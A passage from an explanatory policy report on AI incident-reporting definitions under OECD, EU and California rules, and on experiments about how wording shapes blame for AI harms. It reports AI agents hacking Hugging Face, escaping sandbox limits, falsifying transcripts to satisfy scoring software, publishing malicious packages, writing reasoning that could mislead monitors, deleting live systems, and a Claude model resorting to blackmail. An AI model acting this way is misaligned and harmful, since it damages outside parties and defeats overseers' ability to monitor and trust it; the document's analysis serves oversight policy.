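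The wording of a definition can also decide whether many small acts count together as one incident. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events". Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not clearly cover harm that accumulates across many small acts. Its example is the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the operators split up an attack and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless.

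"Loss of control" is the most disputed of these terms, but the dispute currently makes no practical difference in California. Even on the broadest reading, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. An earlier version of the bill appears to have been broader. A press release about that version, on the California State Senate website, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents and did not mention injury. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories "to those that actually result in harm". Without that amendment, OpenAI might well have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

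### The 2026 breaches under the OECD and EU definitions

The table applies each definition to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and to the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed.

| Limb | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident: health or critical infrastructure | No | No |
| OECD incident: rights | Possibly, because agents obtained private data | Possibly, because one model read a person's private information |
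| OECD incident: property, communities or environment | Probably, since responding to a break-in costs money | Probably, for the same reason |
| OECD hazard | Yes, at least | Yes, at least |
| EU: death, health or critical infrastructure | No | No |
| EU: fundamental rights | Unlikely on the public facts | Uncertain |
| EU: property or environment | No, if "property" means physical objects | No, if "property" means physical objects |
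| EU: serious cybersecurity breach, as the Commission reads the Act | Probably | Arguable, and weakest for the unreleased research model |
| California: weights, catastrophe or loss of control | No | No |
| California: deception | Possible but doubtful | Unlikely |

Under the OECD's definitions, financial harm to an organisation counts as harm to property, so a break-in that a company has to investigate and repair is an incident. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published is harder to classify. If Anthropic is right that the only systems to install it belonged to security firms looking for threats, that part of the event may have been only a hazard.

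The EU definition is harder to apply. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that serious harm to property is the only outcome that could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach. But "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so on the wording alone OpenAI would have had no duty to report.

Bastians and Herbosch also found no sign in the public record of a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights. However, the rights limb is the only one of the four that does not contain the word "serious". A stricter regulator could therefore argue that a lesser infringement is enough. The definition might then cover the Anthropic incident in which a model read one person's private information, but only if EU data protection law applied to that information, which depends on details such as where the person and the companies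 involved were.

The EU wrote its definition of a serious incident for *AI systems*, meaning products set up for a particular use. It later added rules for general-purpose *models*, the components inside those products, but did not adapt the definition. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The guidelines give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples.

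The guidelines' wording could refer only to attacks on a model. But Bastians and Herbosch argue that the guidelines must also cover some breaches in which the model is the attacker, because in self-exfiltration a model copies itself out of a secure environment. The EU's Code of Practice supports this interpretation, since companies that sign it, including OpenAI, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it directly or indirectly. The interpretation also fits the purpose of the rules, which is for regulators to learn about dangers that only the companies can see.

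Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, though. A company could argue that the EU's legislators listed four outcomes and that the Commission has no power to add a fifth. Bastians and Herbosch accept that a court would need to rely heavily on the definition's purpose to reach the same conclusion as they do.

The Act may also not apply to the model, because it covers only models placed on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the agents' activity had begun but before they broke into Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. Their argument would not apply to an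 incident that involved only an unreleased model, as one of Anthropic's did.

### California's deception limb

Nobody died or was injured in the breaches, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. Deception is therefore the only part of California's definition that might apply. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied that part to the Hugging Face breach and found every element uncertain.

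They noted that the public did not yet know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR's investigation found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which supplied some of the missing evidence. Developers use transcripts to check on a model, so falsifying them looks like a deceptive technique.

California's definition also requires that the model use the deceptive technique "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. METR traced the falsifications to the agents' efforts to satisfy the scoring software, so OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor. A regulator could answer that the agents had also got around the limits of their sandbox, although an agent can do that without deceiving anyone.

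The argument that this part of the definition covers Anthropic's incidents is weaker, because the company found no attempt at concealment. Mythos 5's written reasoning could mislead a monitor, but Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of this. The incidents probably fall outside the definition's wording if "to subvert" requires a purpose, though at least the Mythos 5 incident might be covered if a misleading effect is enough.

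The exception for evaluations applies only when an evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of practice programs, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exception, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises. A company might reply that "this behavior" includes anything a model does to win a hacking contest, but that reading would exempt nearly all misconduct during security tests.

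The exception would apply more naturally to an experiment in which researchers tempt a model to deceive its developer and record whether it does. Without an exception like this, every test that elicited deception could produce a reportable incident, and companies would have a reason to run fewer such tests.

Arnold and Llerena expected the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" to be the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths. They acknowledged that autonomous hacking raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but pointed out that most improvements in AI models do too.

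There is a reasonable argument on the other side, since the risks that California treats as catastrophic include autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. The breach showed that hundreds of agents could attack an outside company for days before their developer noticed. But a developer could answer that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it, because the definition does not specify what an increase should be measured against.

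California's duty also applies only to frontier models, and the internal model may not be one. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* notes that public data does not confirm how much computing power OpenAI used to train it. If the amount was below the threshold for a frontier model, only Sol's part in the breach could have triggered the duty.

### What companies reported and what officials did

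OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about an event in May involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI's agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

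OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv inferred that the company may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly. Euractiv acknowledges in the article that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting, although the headline implies that OpenAI failed to follow the EU's rules. If the law's wording did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, it may not have required the company to report this less serious event either.

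It is unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report with the AI Office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the office had "started enforcing these rules" and had asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A request for information is an early step and does not establish that a company broke the law. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events.

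It is unclear whether any company filed an incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services. Even if one did, the public may learn little about it. The office must publish a yearly report from January 2027, but the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the breaches by ordering officials to recommend changes to state law (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). One change was to update the definition of critical safety incidents "to include a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order implies that the existing definition did not clearly cover them.

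*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting and giving the state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. Nick Maduros, the official whose agency prepared them, said that recent events had made clear the need for more oversight and transparency. What companies must report will not change until the state changes the law.

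Without a clear duty to report, companies have handled disclosure differently from one incident to the next. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach two days after a security alert led it to investigate. But Fischer and Presta write that it waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

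### Wider or narrower triggers

Governments know much less than companies do about advanced models, and Arnold and Llerena argue for wider triggers mainly because reports are supposed to close that gap. If a company has to report only after mass casualties or enormous damage, the government will already have heard about the event. The deception limb has a different weakness, which is that someone must work out what a model was trying to do and how much catastrophic risk has grown before they can tell whether it applies. Often nobody can judge this without the investigation that a report is meant to start.

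The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names early warning as one aim of reporting. A definition based on actual harm can partly serve that aim, because one death may warn of a fault in thousands of other systems. It works badly for dangers where the first serious case could be a disaster.

LawAI therefore wants California to list observable events that companies must report. These would include an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no harm resulted. This list would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. LawAI would also add near misses and apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, however much computing power was used to train them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the proposed federal FRONTIER Act,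 three of the bill's four reporting triggers also require no harm, and companies would have 72 hours to report.

Narrow triggers would limit the number of reports. Models in tests often try to get around restrictions. Mythos 5 tried in more than half of Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software and data work, and Arnold and Llerena themselves cite a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every successful circumvention were reportable, including those in sealed tests, an emergency office could receive far more reports than it could read and might miss a serious one. LawAI's list would be more workable if "circumvention" covered only cases in which a model reached something outside the test, or if companies could report minor cases together.

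Reporting also takes time from people who may still be trying to stop an attack. This objection is weaker against California's present law, which requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice for a wide range of events and a detailed investigation for a narrower range. The EU already accepts an incomplete first report from providers of high-risk systems.

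A wide reporting duty could also penalise openness. The AI Office reportedly sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both published long accounts of their failures. If companies conclude that disclosure leads to investigations, they may disclose less. They may also look less hard for incidents, since they can't report incidents they haven't found.

Mandatory reporting solves part of this problem by removing the advantage that secretive companies have over open ones. The rest depends on how companies are treated after they report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the EU could go further and offer a *safe harbour* that protects those who report from sanctions, as aviation does. A complete safe harbour would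 also protect reckless companies. As a milder alternative, Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

Reports also need to reach people who can act on them. The California provision, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows officials to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Other AI developers are not on that list, although they may be running similar tests with the same weaknesses. LawAI proposes sending confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability and giving the state power to compel records and testimony.

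Even a well-written definition depends on companies noticing incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for escalating AI incidents against ten real and constructed cases. They found that the criteria depend on clear definitions and available data as well as on the rule that triggers a report, and that gaps in the definitions or data make the criteria systematically miss some incidents. Anthropic, for example, did not discover the earliest of its incidents until months afterwards, and no change to the definition would have produced a report in the meantime. LawAI would therefore combine wider triggers with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

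## Experiments on wording and blame

Most people meet words such as "rogue" and "hallucination" in news reports that don't define them, and critics expect such words to affect whom readers blame. Brookings, a US think tank, warns that describing AI in human-like terms in policy "can blur responsibility". Three experiments from 2026 are relevant to this claim, and two earlier ones help to interpret them. None of these experiments tested the labels that companies and journalists use for AI incidents.

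### Human-like wording in background articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, changed the style of articles about AI but kept the content the same. They edited three articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, making a human-like version and a plainer version of each set. The human-like versions used verbs that people associate with human activity, and presented the AI as acting by itself instead of as a tool that somebody uses. In one article, for example, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plainer one.

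The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered a survey, read seven or eight pages, and answered a second survey. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained. Of these, 718 had read one of the four edited sets. The other 97 had read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including one on experiments in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail.

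The surveys measured views on responsibility by describing short cases of harm. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself from most to least responsible. On average, every group ranked the user first and the AI last. Other questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

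The wording made little or no difference. Among people who read about language models, the AI's average rank moved by 0.01 in the human-like group and 0.07 in the plainer group, on a scale from 1 to 3. Hou and colleagues assessed such differences with *Bayes factors*, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the answers about the AI's responsibility and about loss of control were each about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. Twelve of the thirteen measures favoured "no effect", and the other was inconclusive.

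The evidence is weaker for language models alone. The factor was 2.8 for the AI's responsibility and 1.9 for loss of control, and Hou and colleagues treat anything below 3 as inconclusive. The clear results on these two questions therefore depend partly on people who read articles about recommendation systems, which journalists seldom describe as going rogue.

A single session of reading the alarming articles changed some opinions. On five-point scales, readers' view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. But the session didn't clearly change anyone's ranking of responsibility, so these results don't show that the responsibility questions could have detected an effect.

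The result on loss of control is also hard to interpret. Agreement with statements about it fell in all five groups, probably because the second survey's statements were more extreme. One was that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among readers of the alarming articles, but by 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. Those articles may therefore have raised concern about loss of control, but the researchers compared that group only with its own earlier answers.

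People may also describe AI in human terms regardless of what they have just read. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) reports interviews with 28 non-experts about language models, one of whom complained that Microsoft's Copilot "feels very needy". If readers already think of AI this way, removing a few humanlike verbs from an article may do little to change their view.

Hou and colleagues varied the language of the background articles but described the cases of harm in the same way to everyone. They therefore tested whether human-like language affects how people later judge a separate event. The experiment's main limitation for incident reports is that it did not test whether calling an agent "rogue" affects how people judge what that agent did.

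### Who chose the goal and the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, changed the facts of the story instead of its style. In their basic scenario, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants from the UK and the US rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI had each caused the loss and how much blame each deserved. They also judged how far each could have foreseen the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

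In a first study with 50 people, the AI scored 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss. The researchers then recruited about 160 others and gave each of them one of three versions of the story.

| What happened in the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
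| The AI chose both the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The AI carried out the hacking in all three versions. The scores depended on whether the user had told it to. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference, even though, when it did, it wanted money to gain influence over society. Participants who explained their scores often mentioned intention, foresight or autonomy.

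In another study, the AI gave the orders. When it told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed, the person scored about 83 for causing the loss and the AI about 57. An AI that obeyed the same order from a person had scored only 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less free to refuse than a human would be. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack the accounts, the person scored above 90 and the AI below 30.

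The researchers also added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had skipped the tests. Participants considered the company a major cause in both. When the AI had chosen the means, adding the company significantly lowered the user's scores but left the AI's largely unchanged. People who blamed the AI were therefore still willing to hold its developer responsible.

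The last study split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's score for causing the loss was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system, although the user had done the same thing in both stories. This difference is closer to an effect of description, because a writer can choose whether to mention an agent's model and its surrounding software separately. An account of the PocketOS deletion that separates Claude from Cursor's software might similarly make the customer's part seem smaller.

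That comparison is less reliable than the one between the three versions in the table. Carro and Lagnado recruited participants separately for each study, and those in the last study were on average about eight years older than those who had read about a single system. All five studies also used the same kind of crime. An illegal break-in may attract more blame than a careless deletion, and a user who orders a robbery is very different from an employee who leaves an agent's permissions too broad.

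### Wording in the account of the harm

Other experiments have varied the description of the event that people judge. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe one by Fausey and Boroditsky about a woman who starts a fire at a table. Some participants read that she "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Other researchers later replicated the result.

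Petersen and Almor compared two descriptions of an AI system called "Dr. A.I." that gives dangerous medical advice. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." In both versions, several people go to hospital and one dies. The final sample was 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately.

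The average rating of the AI's responsibility was almost the same in the two versions, at 50 and 49 out of 100. In a statistical model, however, students who had used AI little held it more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience did not. This could matter for news reports, because many readers have little experience of agents. But the result is fairly fragile (p = 0.032) and comes from a small sample in which most people rated their own experience as low.

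The finding about the company needs even more caution. According to the model, the agent version lowered the company's responsibility, but the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version, at 72 compared with 69. A model that takes experience into account can differ from the raw averages, but the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The versions also differ in more than grammar, since only the agent version calls the advice an error. In a 2025 dissertation, Petersen reports further experiments in which presenting an AI as an agent raised its perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes.

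Road safety researchers have found a larger effect. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues tested different versions of a news article about a driver hitting a pedestrian. One edit changed "A pedestrian was hit and killed" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car", according to the Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020). BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, reports that focusing on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30 per cent. Articles that connected a crash with others also increased support for pavements, crossings and lower speed limits.

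The researchers changed several phrases together, so the result can't be attributed to a single word such as "accident". The result also concerns which facts a reporter includes. In *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), an article for journalists, they advise anyone who mentions that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk to check whether there was one to use, since a true statement can still mislead. For example, a report on Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe that mentions only her crossing outside a crosswalk suggests a different culprit from one that mentions only Uber's failure to plan for people who do so.

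A crash report that says "the car hit her" leaves out the driver. Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, points out that nobody says "a hammer hit a person". Unlike a car or a hammer, an AI agent chooses some of its own actions, so "the agent deleted the database" may accurately describe the last step of an incident. It misleads only if readers conclude that no person or company contributed.

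### When the AI cannot be held at fault

A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame that people would like to place on the system. Their 199 participants, all Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, each acted as a juror in two of four invented lawsuits. The researchers first taught them the three conditions for legally relevant fault: the party acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

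One of the lawsuits resembles the real deletions of company data. The owner of an online electronics shop shares a server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The shop owner labels nothing and ignores two emails recommending backups. The neighbour gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full, assumes the old orders are irrelevant, and deletes them without asking. Most of the data belonged to the shop, which loses $100,000.

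Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, which in these lawsuits had also developed the system. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide it all again among the other three.

In the first round, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two lawsuits. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault in the server case, because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame. Of the 389 usable answers, each about one lawsuit, 97 (about a quarter) blamed the AI.

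Participants who saw everyday AI systems as having more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI. The correlations were about 0.1, and the true values could be zero. People can evidently blame an AI without thinking it has feelings or plans. Some participants reasoned that the AI had acted independently, and others that it had done what its developer allowed.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. How often this happens depends on what counts as leakage. An example is three participants who began with the same answer in a case about a leaked manuscript.

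| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company, so none leaked to the victim or user. Participant B scaled up the shares of the company, victim and user to total 100 per cent, keeping their proportions the same. This is leakage in the *absolute* sense, because the victim and user now have more fault than at first. Participant C also changed the proportions in the company's favour, which is leakage in the *proportional* sense as well.

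Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. The blame went only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 27 per cent of the answers for which the researchers could calculate it. The 73 per cent figure depends on the view that the company should take all of the AI's blame. This view is reasonable, since employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes, and one participant wrote that the "creator should bear the burden". But it is a view about what the law should do, and someone who only scales up the remaining shares has not turned against the victim.

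Leakage can cost a victim money because courts in many US states reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's own fault. If the lost book deal in the manuscript case was worth $100,000, participant A's verdict would let the author recover up to $90,000, and participant C's up to $75,000. Shifting blame to the user can also cost the victim money, because a user is less likely than a company to be able to pay. The user's extra share of blame resembles the moral crumple zone, although the user in these lawsuits is not always operating the system when the harm occurs.

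The researchers propose making negligent deployers and users *jointly and severally liable*, which would let the victim collect the whole sum owed from either. This would help when blame shifts to the user but not when it shifts to the victim. One objection is that jurors might assign a little unearned fault to a rich company to make it pay everything. In a third round, the researchers explained such rules to some participants, and few changed their verdicts in ways that affected who had to pay. Those who did usually gave a new reason based on the facts, without mentioning the money. One raised the company's fault from 10 per cent to 51 per cent, the threshold at which it would also have to pay the user's share.

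The design may overstate leakage in ordinary trials. Nguyen and colleagues wrote every lawsuit so that the victim had contributed to the harm, and in two of the four the company had not contributed. But only about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from those two, so they do not explain most of the effect. No comparison group answered twice without being told that the AI could not be at fault, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. Real jurors would also hear lawyers argue about the company's role and would discuss the case with each other.

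The way participants are asked to assign blame also affects the results. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which people who saw an AI as human-like assigned less blame to the company when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. The first format resembles the task of a jury that assigns percentages of fault, and the second resembles the position of a newspaper reader, who can blame one party without blaming another less.

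Blame can also shift between parties when their scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado scored each party's blame separately, and the user's score fell when they added a developer or a second component. Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that increasing the blame on either a human or a machine reduced the blame on the other. In their three studies, which had 628 participants in total, blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that party was human.

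### What this means for "rogue" and "user error"

The studies are compatible, because they changed different things in different places.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Where they changed it | Did judgements of blame or responsibility change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Style | Background articles | Little or not at all |
| Carro and Lagnado | Who chose the goal and the means | The account of the harm | Yes, by a lot |
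| Petersen and Almor | Grammar and a few details | The account of the harm | Yes for the AI, but only among people with little experience of AI |
| Goddard and colleagues | The focus of a news report | The account of the harm | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether the AI could be at fault | The instructions to jurors | Yes, often towards the victim or user |

An incident label usually combines style with a claim about facts. "Rogue" describes a system as if it were a person, which is a matter of style, but "rogue" and "user error" also imply different things about who decided what. "Hallucination" is closer to pure style, because "false answer" describes the same event. The results of Hou and colleagues are therefore more relevant to the dispute over "hallucination", although they didn't test the word in a report of a particular mistake.

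A label that implies facts could affect blame in two steps. It changes what some readers believe happened, and that belief changes whom they blame. Carro and Lagnado's results support the second step. In their story, the AI received about 26 points more blame when it had chosen the means than when the user had ordered the hacking. How much a label changes readers' beliefs is unknown. If "rogue" persuaded half of all readers that nobody had ordered an action, and the 26 points applied to them, average blame for the AI would rise by 13 points. If it persuaded one reader in ten, average blame would rise by less than 3 points.

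A label probably changes blame to the extent that it changes what readers believe about who decided what. It should have the most influence in a headline or a short company statement, where readers have little other information, and less in a detailed account that describes the instructions, the permissions and the agent's choices.

People who read different accounts of the December 2025 interruption at Amazon would probably assign blame differently because they believed different things about the event, not because one account used more human-like wording. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate a live environment. A reader who saw only Amazon's phrase "user error" might assume that an engineer had ordered the deletion, which neither Amazon nor the newspaper claimed.

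The experiments do not show that calling an agent "rogue" protects the company behind it. Petersen and Almor's students held the company more responsible than the AI (71 compared with 49), and Carro and Lagnado's participants considered a careless developer a major cause even when the AI had chosen to hack. The experiments also do not show that companies and journalists can use any label without consequences. Hou and colleagues note that a small effect could matter if it reached a very large public.

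### What researchers have yet to test

No published experiment appears to have presented people with the same AI incident under the different labels used in real reports. Such a study could describe a deleted database and attribute the deletion to a "rogue agent", a "malfunction", "user error" or no named cause. Half of the readers would also learn who chose to delete the database and who had granted access. The researchers would ask readers what they believed had happened before asking about blame. More detailed reports would solve the problem if the labels affected the answers only of readers without the extra facts. If the labels affected everyone's answers, investigators would need to choose their words more carefully even in detailed reports.

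The experiments also don't show how repeated exposure affects readers. Hou and colleagues' experiment took participants 38 minutes on average, whereas the public reads about "rogue agents" for months. People who see the phrase many times may respond to it more strongly or stop noticing it. Researchers could test this by following the same people over several months while varying the wording of the news they receive.

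The effect of corrections also needs testing, because none of these experiments gave people one label and later replaced it with another. People who read only Anthropic's July account of its test breaches may still blame the test set-up. Those who also read its September diagnosis of misalignment may have changed their minds completely, partly or not at all.

The samples leave out many of the people whose judgements have the greatest effect. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone with a computer science background, Petersen and Almor tested students, and Nguyen and colleagues' jurors worked alone. Regulators, judges, insurers and safety engineers may rely less on a label because they can ask for the records, or more if the label determines which department handles the case.

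The experiments measured opinions about invented events and did not test whether a label affects what an organisation does next, such as retraining a model, narrowing its permissions or dismissing an employee.
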